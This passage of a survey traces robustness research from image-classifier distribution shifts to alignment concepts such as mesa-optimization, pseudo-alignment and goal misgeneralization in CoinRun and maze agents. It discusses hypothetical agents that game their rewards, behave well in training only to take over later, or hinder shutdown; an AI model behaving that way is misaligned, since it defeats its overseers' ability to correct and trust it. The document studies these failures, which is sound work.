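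Only much larger and more varied training sets improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, and they did not do so reliably. A network trained on a billion Instagram images had effective robustness of 1.5 points on the rebuilt ImageNet set, but one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23 points. Training on smaller random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness, so the amount of data alone does not seem to explain the gains.

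Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues disagreed with this pessimism. They collected 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, such as paintings, toys and embroideries, which ImageNet had excluded, and measured models' error rates on them.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Adversarial | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
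| Images repainted in the style of artworks | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| Two methods that distort training images heavily (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |

Adversarial training produced the smallest gap and the most errors, so whether the network counts as robust depends on the definition. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines robustness as similar performance in training and testing, and states that a model that performs very poorly on both can still be robust. By that definition, the adversarially trained network is the most robust in this comparison, although it would be the worst choice for recognising a toy lighthouse.

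The heavy distortions improved recognition of the renditions by more than ten points and barely reduced accuracy on photographs. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 real blurry photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues took this as evidence against the claim that artificial benchmarks and real shifts are unrelated. They were responding to an earlier version of the Taori paper, titled *When Robustness Doesn't Promote Robustness*. The 2020 text is milder than the position they attack. It reports that transfer is "often" small, accepts that particular artificial changes might predict particular natural ones, and gives the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix an effective robustness of 11.2 points on the renditions. The two groups disagree more about how to summarise the data than about the data themselves.

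Their results on adversarial training also differ by network. Taori and colleagues found that one adversarially trained model, with a component for cleaning up its internal signals, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of +5.7 on the renditions. Only models trained on extra data did better, with an effective robustness of up to 29.1 points. Adversarial training can therefore help on a natural shift such as renditions, which have unusual textures, but neither paper found a gain that held across shifts.

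No other method helped in every case either. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from street photographs taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada. The error rate was 27.2% on photographs from those countries, 28.6% on photographs taken with an older camera and 56.7% on photographs from France. No method reduced the error rate for France by much.

Pretraining on Instagram images cut one network's error on renditions from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram has many images of drawings and toys. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the renditions may therefore not have been a distribution shift for that network. A test set is out-of-distribution only relative to a particular training set, and for models trained on scraped images, nobody may know whether a given test set qualifies.

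### When ordinary and shifted accuracy rise together

The straight lines turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on ordinary data. R², which is 1 when all points lie exactly on a line, was 0.995 for a rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, 0.990 for artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Changing the size of the training set or the length of training moved models along the same line.

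Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of how such a line could arise. Suppose each image has a difficulty, and difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Suppose also that each classifier has one number s for its skill, and that it gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

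$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

A new test set changes μ and σ, the mean and spread of image difficulty, but not s, the classifier's skill. Applying the inverse of Φ, the normal cumulative distribution function, to a classifier's accuracies on the old and new test sets makes each a linear function of s, and therefore of the other. Recht and colleagues did not claim that this model is the true explanation, but it is useful for identifying which classifiers would not fit this linear relationship, namely those that are good at some images and bad at others in a way that one number cannot capture.

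Miller and colleagues found exceptions, where accuracy on ordinary test images did not reliably predict accuracy on shifted ones. In Camelyon17, classifiers detect tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data and stains its tissue differently. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. The relationship was also weaker for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and for one version of a wildlife-camera dataset.

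Accuracy can even fall on shifted data as it rises on ordinary data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more passes went with slightly higher accuracy at the hospitals in the training data and lower accuracy at the new one. The pattern was much clearer when they used a method that forces models to rely on different features. It disappeared when they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the normally trained models with ten passes. That plot reproduced the vertical line from an earlier large study, which had concluded that there was no trade-off.

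They found inverse patterns to some extent on four of five further datasets. They warn that choosing a model by its ordinary accuracy, which is common even in research on shifted data, can discard the model that does best after the shift. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features can also make the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on shifted data negative.

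### Shortcuts

Teney and colleagues use image backgrounds to explain the inverse pattern. If one class of object usually appears against one background in training, and the pairing is reversed after the shift, a model that relies on the background becomes more accurate on the old data and less accurate on the new. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on a cue that merely accompanies the right answer.

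Ordinary training can favour a shortcut. In a hypothetical hospital's archive, 95% of the X-rays of ill patients come from a portable scanner that prints a small mark in the corner, and 95% of those of healthy patients come from a fixed scanner that prints none. A classifier that uses only the mark is right 95% of the time, while one that examines the lungs is right 85% of the time with either scanner. Training and testing on the archive therefore both favour the first classifier. At a clinic that has only the portable scanner and where half the patients are ill, the first classifier's accuracy falls to 50%, while the second's stays at 85%.

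Real image networks may use texture as a shortcut. According to the texture-bias hypothesis, they rely on surface patterns more than on shape, and so fail to recognize a knitted or painted version of an object. In support of this, training on distorted images improved accuracy on the renditions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich found that adding images in the style of artworks to the training data lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3. But distorting textures did not help on the French shop fronts, which does not fit the hypothesis.

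A shortcut resembles the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues, but it can fail without an attacker when conditions differ in a new setting, and people may be able to see it easily. The robot that went to the yellow boxes earlier may have learned a shortcut, and alignment researchers later reported agents that competently pursued a cue that had only appeared alongside the reward in training.

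Teney and colleagues call the underlying problem misspecification, because the usual training loss favours models with high ordinary accuracy over models with high shifted accuracy. The problem is underspecification when many models do equally well on the training data and differ only after the shift, so the training data can't show which one is right. The X-ray archive is misspecified, because relying on the mark gives a lower loss than relying on the lungs. If the mark and the lungs had each given the right answer 95% of the time, the archive would have been underspecified.

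### One formula for attackers and shifts

Distributionally robust optimisation is a way of training for the worst data distribution in a chosen set. In symbols, it looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q\in\mathcal U(\mathcal D)} \; \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

where D is the training distribution, U(D) is a set of distributions that the developers consider possible, and Q is the member of that set with the highest average loss. Huber's estimate, which does best under the worst distribution near the normal one, follows the same idea. The choice of U(D) determines what kind of robustness one gets:

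- If it contains only D, the formula is ordinary training.
- If it contains every distribution that one can produce from D by altering each image within a limit S, the formula is adversarial training. The attacker can choose separately for each image, so the worst average loss equals the average of the worst losses, which is what Mądry and colleagues minimise.
- If it contains every mixture of some named groups, the formula minimises the loss of the worst group. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on one group.

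In the invented archive, the groups would be the four combinations of illness and scanner. The classifier that looks for the mark gets 0% on ill patients from the fixed scanner, while the one that examines the lungs gets 85% on every group. Training for accuracy on the worst group therefore favors the classifier that examines the lungs. Taori and colleagues report that this approach has produced vision models with higher accuracy on their worst groups. But to use it here, the developers would have to know about the scanner beforehand.

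Adhikarla and colleagues go further and classify adversarial attacks as one type of distribution shift. This is mathematically fair, but training against attacks does not necessarily prepare a model for other shifts, because training with this formula protects only against distributions in the chosen set. Changing each pixel value in an existing photograph by at most 8 does not produce a photograph of a different dog or of a French pharmacy. A larger set could include such photographs, but nobody knows how to describe natural shifts precisely enough to define it, and a set large enough to be safe would probably contain so much implausible data that accuracy would suffer.

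Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues similarly note that out-of-distribution generalisation lacks the exact formulation that adversarial robustness has. They still see adversarial accuracy as a useful lower bound on accuracy under some common corruptions. The bound holds when the corruption stays within the attacker's limit, as faint noise may, and fails for thick fog.

The formula also omits the loss of ordinary accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. Where accuracy on shifted data follows ordinary accuracy, this loss lowers both. The gain against shifts has to exceed the loss, and in the video clips it usually did not. Teney and colleagues argue that the conflict between ordinary and shifted accuracy arises when shifts are severe. Under mild shifts, the features that help on ordinary data still help, but under severe shifts some of them reduce accuracy. They treat adversarial inputs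 as an extreme case of severe shift.

There is less evidence on distributionally robust optimisation, because Taori and colleagues found no pretrained ImageNet models that used it. They cite a comparison of eight algorithms that learn from several distributions to handle a new one, in which ordinary training did as well or better.

### Whether accuracy is the right measure

Nearly all of these studies measure robustness by accuracy on a second test set. Carvalho, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that this practice has no theoretical justification. They propose a score based on posterior agreement, a theory for validating models, and test it on adversarial attacks and shifts between domains. They report that it distinguishes between models more clearly than accuracy does and needs no correct labels for the shifted data.

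That last property is useful because a hospital that installs a classifier seldom has labelled X-rays of its own at the start. But without correct answers, neither this score nor any other can distinguish a classifier that is consistently right from one that is consistently wrong. For example, a classifier that labels every X-ray "healthy" is perfectly consistent.

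## 2015 to 2020: alignment researchers split robustness into capability and objective

Researchers concerned with the long-term safety of AI used "robust" much more broadly than image-recognition researchers, who were debating pixels and test sets. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the agenda behind an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. It defines an AI system as robust if its benefits are certain because it does what people want. It lists four areas of robustness research. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, and validity means ensuring that meeting those requirements does not lead to bad behavior. Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system, and control means enabling people to correct it once it is running.

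"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) illustrates a validity failure with a robot vacuum cleaner that has to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. The robot will repeatedly dump the same dirt and clean it up again, which meets its requirement because the requirement is wrong. In this usage, a badly chosen objective is a robustness problem.

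Other safety researchers soon separated the two. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents by the step at which the designers went wrong, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot as an example. If the designers reward the robot for an office without visible mess, and it disables its vision, they have chosen the wrong objective. If the cleaning methods it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor, the objective may be fine but the training data insufficient. Amodei and colleagues used "robustness" only for the factory-floor problem, which they called robustness to distributional shift.

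*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) turned this separation into a definition. The researchers, at DeepMind, built small test worlds on a grid. Each world has a reward function R, which the agent receives, and a performance function R*, which is hidden from the agent and measures what the designers want. If R and R* are identical, the world poses a robustness problem. If they differ, it poses a specification problem. In one specification problem, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses a point at every step. The shortest route pushes a box into a place from which the agent cannot push it back. R* deducts 5 or 10 points for this, but R deducts nothing.

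This definition counts both distribution shift and adversaries as robustness problems, although Hendrycks and Dietterich later distinguished them. Leike and colleagues cited the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced adversarial examples, but they used a broader notion of adversaries, in which an agent has to detect whether the intentions around it are friendly or hostile. Their robustness problems also covered agents that can modify themselves and agents that must stay safe while they are still learning. Two standard learning algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well but struggled to reach the best possible score on the robustness problems.

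In September 2018, *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog* (Vika, 2018) announced a post by Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini that sorted AI safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET uses the same three categories in its briefs for policymakers.

The test in the gridworlds compares two functions that people wrote, R and R*, and leaves out what the agent learned to pursue. Suppose an agent receives the right reward in training and then, in a new world, skilfully navigates to the wrong place. Because R equals R*, this counts as a robustness problem under the test, as does an agent bumping into walls.

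### Benign and malign failures

Paul Christiano, one of Amodei's co-authors, distinguished these two cases in February 2018. He worried that a powerful system could do irreversible damage in a single failure, so he did not consider good average performance on the training distribution sufficient. He called a failure benign if the system performs poorly because it lacks the ability to handle a new situation. Its behavior may then be erratic or serve an outside attacker. He called a failure malign if the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal.

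Christiano compared benign failures to security vulnerabilities and thought they might even pose an existential risk in a high-stakes situation, as human incompetence can. But unlike malign failures, they do not systematically work against what people value. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He hoped that malign failures would be rarer and that developers could rule them out.

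This worst case differs from the one in the min-max formula. The classifier of Mądry and colleagues has to give the right label under every permitted change to an image, while Christiano's system may give any number of wrong answers as long as none is catastrophic. He thought this might be an "easy" property, meaning one that a model could satisfy by a wide margin, and therefore easier to prove. The failure that image researchers had studied most was a classifier being fooled by a doctored photograph. Christiano was prepared to tolerate this failure because, by his definitions, it is usually benign, since the error serves an attacker.

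He still borrowed their method, adversarial training, as one of the three techniques he proposed. The others were verification and transparency, or looking inside a model to see how it reaches its decisions. He also explained why testing alone would fall short. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, the 30th takes 34 years and the 40th about 35,000 years. The world is far more varied than any test, so a deployed system will fail in ways its testers had no chance of finding.

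Christiano considered transparency more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. A malign failure requires competence, and a part of a model trained by gradient descent becomes competent only by doing something on the training data. Whatever produces the malign failure must therefore already be active in training, under conditions where it does no harm, and inspectors could look for it there without searching all possible inputs. He gave the example of aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The humans would always work diligently in behavioural tests, but looking inside their heads might reveal that they do so only because they expect to die otherwise.

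He acknowledged that the line between the two kinds of failure is not always clear. Suppose a system predicts what people want and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is a failure of competence, but the search will find strategies that exploit the error, so the system ends up working competently against what people want.

### Robustly aligned and pseudo-aligned

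Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the malign case a detailed vocabulary in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its human designer did the searching and the cap itself runs no search. Image classifiers are generally not optimizers either.

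A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches for good parameters. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call the loss or reward it optimizes the base objective. The trained network may itself run a search, for example by comparing plans. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses in its search the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good results in training.

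In symbols, if the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective,

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and π is a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its actions. Training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective does not appear in the first expression, so training affects it only through the behavior it produces.

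A mesa-optimizer is robustly aligned if its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective across distributions. It is pseudo-aligned if the two agree on past training data but not across possible future data, whether in testing, deployment or further training.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to navigate mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives 1 point for reaching a door, which in these mazes is equivalent to giving 1 point for reaching something red. The programmers then put the agent into mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

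| Maze | Where the agent goes | Points for "reach a door" | Points for "reach something red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Red door | 1 | 1 |
| New | Blue door | 1 | 0 |
| New | Red object | 0 | 1 |

An agent that reliably finds the blue door is robustly aligned, and one that reliably finds the red object is pseudo-aligned. Both navigate well.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the modifier is still the data distribution, as in the studies of shifted photographs, but the target is now the model's learned objective instead of its accuracy. A robustly aligned agent may still get lost and score badly, while a pseudo-aligned agent will score perfectly as long as the doors stay red. Accuracy on a second test set can therefore reveal pseudo-alignment only if the shift happens to make the learned and intended objectives lead to different behavior.

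Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two problems. The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and the outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt is a failure of outer alignment because its requirement was wrong from the start, unlike the reward in the maze.

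### Why training might select the wrong objective

Hubinger and colleagues compare the maze problem to adversarial examples. In both cases, they argue, there are many ways to do well in training besides the one the programmers had in mind. This resembles underspecification in the image studies. The comparison fits the photographs of Ilyas and colleagues less well, because tiny patterns in those photographs did predict the labels, so the loss rewarded the classifier for using them. The training mazes favour neither "reach something red" nor "reach a door", since both earn the same reward.

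More informative data may not be enough. In another of their examples, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay is evidence that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximises button presses and one that maximises lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. Training can't distinguish them because it compares only their behaviour.

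They use cleaning robots to show several ways in which a pseudo-aligned system could do well in training:

- A robot that maximises the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor will clean well, until it finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again.
- A robot that maximises the dust in its container will vacuum the floor, until it finds the soil in a potted plant.
- A robot that minimises the total amount of stuff in existence will clean a room if it mistakenly believes that this destroys the dirt. Once it learns more about the world, it will stop cleaning.
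- A network may be unable to represent the base objective exactly, so that even the best available mesa-objective is only an approximation.

The robot with the mistaken belief is the oddest case, because correcting its reasoning would make it stop behaving well.

Hubinger and colleagues also argued that pursuing a learned proxy for a goal can take less computation than pursuing the goal itself. A child who cared only about passing on genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Evolution instead produced children who dislike pain. Humans were their main illustration of the framework, because evolution selected for reproduction but people sometimes decide not to have children. They called this an analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but didn't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. They did not demonstrate a mesa-objective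 in any trained network, and they said the conditions under which mesa-optimizers arise were very poorly understood.

### Two kinds of robustness

Vladimir Mikulik, who also co-wrote the 2019 paper, described a framing that the group found useful but had not fitted into the paper. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well a system keeps working outside its training distribution. Mikulik proposed two dimensions, roughly capabilities and alignment. In a new situation, a mesa-optimizer can score badly on the base objective because its capabilities do not generalise, or because its capabilities generalise but its objective does not. He matched these to Christiano's benign and malign failures, respectively.

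Suppose three agents each reached the door in 98 of 100 training mazes. Each is then given 100 new mazes with a blue door and a red object.

| Agent | Ends at the blue door | Ends at the red object | Wanders until time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 91 |

B and C are equally bad on the usual single scale, accuracy after the shift. On Mikulik's two scales, B has kept its capabilities and C has not. If the red objects are valuable vases that break at a touch, C is the better agent. But if C also learned to seek red things, and its developers improve its navigation in unfamiliar mazes without changing what it seeks, its capabilities become more robust and it starts to break vases as often as B. Mikulik concluded that robust capabilities are good only insofar as robust alignment matches them. He thought people might prefer some systems to be totally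 confused in new situations rather than competently pursue the wrong objective, since a capable enough agent could hinder attempts to shut it down.

He admitted that he had no obvious way to measure the two axes, whereas the single scale can be measured by the difference in performance on the base objective between the training distribution and other data. The table separates B from C only because whoever designed the test guessed that redness mattered. If C was heading for the darkest corner of each maze and got there every time, the table would list a competent agent as incompetent. Researchers later disputed whether the axes are distinct, and from 2021 others tested the idea on real agents in mazes and in the platform game CoinRun.

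### A question from the other vocabulary

Someone asked on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, how robustness differs from inner alignment. The questioner used the machine learning sense of robustness, continued good performance on inputs unlike the training set, and described inner alignment as the problem of getting a policy that robustly pursues the objective people trained it on. The two looked alike because failures of either kind lead to unforeseen behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

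The questioner could draw a distinction based on competence and intent. A self-driving car trained only in sunny weather might miss a red light in the snow, which would be an honest mistake. An advanced AI might behave well only until it was powerful enough to take over. But a reinforcement-learning agent just receives inputs and selects actions, and the questioner could not see where its intent would be.

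Hubinger answered that inner alignment is a type of robustness problem, though not the whole of robustness. He gave two readings of the term. The first, from the 2019 paper, concerns the objective of a learned search, so it refers to something definite in a network that runs a search. The second separates competence from intent. He called this split "fairly reasonable" and thought a maze example made it clear even for agents that do not obviously run a search.

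In this exchange, someone who knew one vocabulary was reasonably puzzled by the other, without having misread either term. Hubinger's answer resolves the puzzle for agents with an internal search. For other agents, it relies on an objective that observers infer from behavior, and the questioner had doubted that such an objective exists. The question also used only one of the two machine-learning meanings of robustness, since it mentioned shifted inputs but not attackers.

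Others on the forum were already using "inner alignment failure" for any model that keeps most of its abilities in a new setting but pursues a different objective there, whether or not it runs a search. In November 2020, *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed the name "objective robustness" for the broad meaning and treated inner alignment as one part of it.

### Hubinger's definitions and how they fit together

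Several of the definitions rely on the behavioural objective, which the 2019 paper introduced as the objective that a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Formally, it is the objective that would be recovered by perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers from a system's actions the reward they would maximise. By this definition, even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but that objective is uninformative.

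| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | The agent takes no actions that people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic |
| Intent alignment | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with humans |
| Outer alignment | All models that perform optimally on the objective function, given perfect training and infinite data, are intent aligned |
| Robustness | The agent performs well on its base objective even in deployment or off the training distribution |
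| Objective robustness | The optimal policy for the agent's behavioural objective is impact aligned with the base objective |
| Capability robustness | The agent performs well on its behavioural objective even in deployment or off the training distribution |
| Inner alignment | The optimal policy for a mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is impact aligned with the base objective |

The mention of an optimal policy sets aside the agent's mistakes. It directs attention to what a perfect pursuer of the same objective would do. Hubinger linked the terms by three implications:

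$$\begin{aligned}
\text{inner alignment} &\Rightarrow \text{objective robustness}\\
\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{objective robustness} &\Rightarrow \text{intent alignment}\\
\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} &\Rightarrow \text{impact alignment}
\end{aligned}$$

Inner alignment implies objective robustness because a mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective should match the mesa-objective that produces its behaviour. If the mesa-objective agrees with the base objective, the behavioural objective should too. Objective robustness does not imply inner alignment, because an agent that finds doors by fixed habits, without any search, can be objective robust but has no mesa-objective to align.

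Outer alignment and objective robustness together imply intent alignment. If the base objective measures what people care about, and the agent's behavioural objective agrees with the base objective, then the behavioural objective agrees with what people care about. An objective-robust agent trained on a reward for making as many paperclips as possible is not intent aligned, because the reward is not outer aligned.

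Intent alignment and capability robustness together imply impact alignment, because the agent then has an acceptable objective and pursues it effectively in new situations. Inner and outer alignment are not enough by themselves, because they lead to intent alignment, and a well-meaning but incompetent agent can still cause a disaster.

Hubinger offered an equivalent arrangement centred on robustness. Objective robustness and capability robustness together make up robustness, which combines with outer alignment to give impact alignment. Robustness therefore keeps its out-of-distribution meaning and covers both of Mikulik's dimensions. The arrangement has no separate category for adversarial robustness, although one could read "off-distribution" broadly enough to include an attacker's inputs.

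### Objections to the definitions

Hubinger left "performs well" undefined, and the last implication depends on it. Suppose an agent's objective is to deliver parcels without harming anyone, and it succeeds on 999 trips out of 1,000 but causes a fatal accident on the other. It performs well on its behavioural objective on average, and an agent that pursued that objective perfectly would harm nobody, but this agent is not impact aligned. The implication holds only if performing "well" excludes every catastrophic mistake. That makes capability robustness a worst-case condition, which is much harder to meet than good average accuracy on shifted data.

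One commenter on the post made a related complaint, that the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory imply no agent can perform too well off its training distribution unless the possible new distributions are restricted. The commenter also imagined a well-intentioned AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher seems to be intent aligned, so by Hubinger's scheme the fault must be a lack of capability robustness, but the commenter couldn't say in what sense the researcher lacked it. The commenter thought mathematical notation and a simple model would have helped.

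Other readers found that an early version defined intent alignment and outer alignment in terms of each other, so Hubinger revised it. Another objection was that a model could score perfectly on any finite dataset by memorising the answers, and such a model hardly seems aligned. Hubinger replied that he meant optimal answers on every input the model ever receives, including in deployment. This answers the objection, but it makes outer alignment depend on more than the training data.

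*Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, a reply from 2021, identified a gap in the definition of objective robustness. The name implies that the objective stays stable when the distribution shifts, but the definition doesn't mention a shift or any other change. In Freiesleben and Grote's template, it has a target but no modifier. The reply supposes that Hubinger meant the word "behavioural" to imply this stability. It proposed defining intent alignment by the mesa-objective, so that inner and outer alignment would lead to it directly. It also proposed replacing capability robustness with "inner robustness", competence at pursuing the mesa-objective after a shift. The drawback is that these definitions apply only to agents that have a mesa-objective.

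A commenter on that reply supported the change with an example that also applies to the invented maze results. In the example, an agent's behaviour in a few tests is consistent with objectives X, Y and Z. A tester picks X, changes the environment and finds that the agent does badly at X. The tester might record a loss of capability even though the agent was never pursuing X. The commenter argued that behavioural objectives therefore depend on which environments the tester tried.

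The same commenter described a theoretical solution. An experimenter who can change at will how actions lead to new states, and who observes what the agent does each time, can recover the agent's reward function, apart from trivial rescaling. The proof assumes a finite set of states, the same states and actions in every environment, and an agent that always acts optimally. The last assumption is very restrictive here, because an agent that always acts optimally has no capability failures to distinguish from objective failures.

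Another participant suggested defining a mesa-objective relative to a set of environments, as in distributionally robust optimisation. That would supply the missing modifier, but someone would again have to choose the set.

*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* raises a more basic problem. The 2019 paper introduces the base objective as a criterion for choosing between systems and the mesa-objective as a criterion for choosing between outputs. Because the two criteria apply to different kinds of thing, it is unclear how they could agree or disagree on a set of data, and robust alignment might be an odd extreme case or impossible. The objection seems weaker against the 2019 paper's formula, where both objectives score policies, and against the maze, where both score the place the agent reaches. It is harder to say what agreement with the loss would be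 for a language model whose loss measures how well it predicts the next word.

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, preferred not to separate capability robustness from objective robustness as sharply as Hubinger did. He expected performance to rise smoothly with more computing power, data and model capacity, without a clear divide between the two. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* calls his approach generalization-focused and Hubinger's objective-focused. Part of the disagreement was about whether mesa-optimizers will exist. One commenter wrote that neither they nor Shah expected mesa-optimizers in practice. This surprised another commenter, who had read an earlier remark in which Shah seemed to expect them from advanced AI.

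In Shah's view, an agent that goes to red objects and an agent that gets lost both need more varied training and a larger model. Hubinger and colleagues gave a reason to doubt this for the red-seeking agent. A larger model and longer training on mazes with red doors would make it better at reaching red things, but reaching red things would still earn exactly the same reward as reaching a door.

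## 2021 to 2026: from objective robustness to goal misgeneralization

The maze with red doors that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019 was a thought experiment. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained agents that stayed competent in a new setting but pursued the wrong goal. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had demonstrated this before.

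jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) described the same experiments in a forum post, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*. They wrote that they hoped to convince machine-learning researchers, especially those who study out-of-distribution robustness, of a problem that many alignment researchers already found obvious. They therefore presented it as a special case of out-of-distribution robustness failure, in which an agent does badly because it appears to optimise something other than the reward.

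They used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance to decide when an agent "appears to optimise" something. On this view, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does, even if it doesn't represent the goal internally.

Koch and colleagues thought such a failure needs three conditions. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn general skills, since otherwise it may just memorise a sequence of moves. A proxy, meaning another objective, must correlate closely with the reward during training. This correlation must then fail in the new setting. These conditions are easy to meet, so the outcome depends heavily on which objective training favours. Koch and colleagues expected training to favour proxies that are simpler than the reward or give the agent more frequent signals.

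### Coins, cheese and keys

The experiments used games adapted from Procgen, a benchmark of simple video games in which a program generates the levels. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen, and most trained on 100,000 levels.

| Game | What earns the reward | Training levels | Test levels | What the agent did in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | Coin always at the far right end | Coin in a random place | Dodged enemies and obstacles, ran to the end and often missed the coin |
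| Maze, first variant | Reaching a piece of cheese | Cheese always in the top right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the top right corner |
| Maze, second variant | Reaching a yellow gem | Gem in a random place | A yellow star and a red gem | Went to the yellow star |
| Keys and chests | Opening a chest, which uses up a key | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

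In CoinRun, they also trained agents on levels where the coin was in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. They then tested every agent with randomly placed coins and counted capability failures, in which the agent died or got stuck, and objective failures, in which it missed the coin and ran to the end. Objective failures became rarer as the share of randomly placed coins in training rose. A reader of the forum post estimated from the graph that 2% cut them to about a third.

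The same reader noticed that capability failures became more common, and suggested that a few randomly placed coins might teach the agent that running right is not enough, but not teach it to do anything else well. If so, some agents stopped pursuing the wrong goal without learning to pursue the right one, which average reward alone would not have shown.

The agent sometimes collected the coin in the test, so it might still have been pursuing the coin to some degree. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different training algorithm and made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had probably been running into the coins by chance. They also found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to find coins anywhere in it.

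Koch and colleagues also examined the network's internals. An earlier study of CoinRun agents had concluded that the network assigned value to the coin. When Koch and colleagues moved the coin, the network's estimate of future reward responded far more strongly to the wall at the end of the level than to the coin. Jacob Hilton pointed out a flaw in this analysis. The network had been trained on one version of CoinRun and tested on a slightly different one, so the images were less familiar to it than the experimenters had realised. He still had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

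The second maze variant tested whether the agent would follow colour or shape. It almost always followed colour (89% of 102 trials in the published version of the paper), except when it got stuck in a corner. This is a failure if the designers wanted a gem collector, but the training reward gave the agent no reason to prefer shape. Similarly, the coin and the end of the level always came together in training, so the reward gave the agent no reason to prefer the coin. Koch and colleagues accepted that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but replied that the problem is hard precisely because the reward alone cannot identify the intended goal.

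In keys and chests, the proxy was never perfect. Collecting keys earns no reward in itself, but when keys are scarce, an agent that looks for keys and opens any chests it passes does well. In the test, only half of the keys were useful. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory in the corner of the screen. Koch and colleagues described its objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The reader who had commented on CoinRun wondered whether it might be "collect all the keys and then open all the chests", which fits much of the same behaviour.

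### The collapse argument

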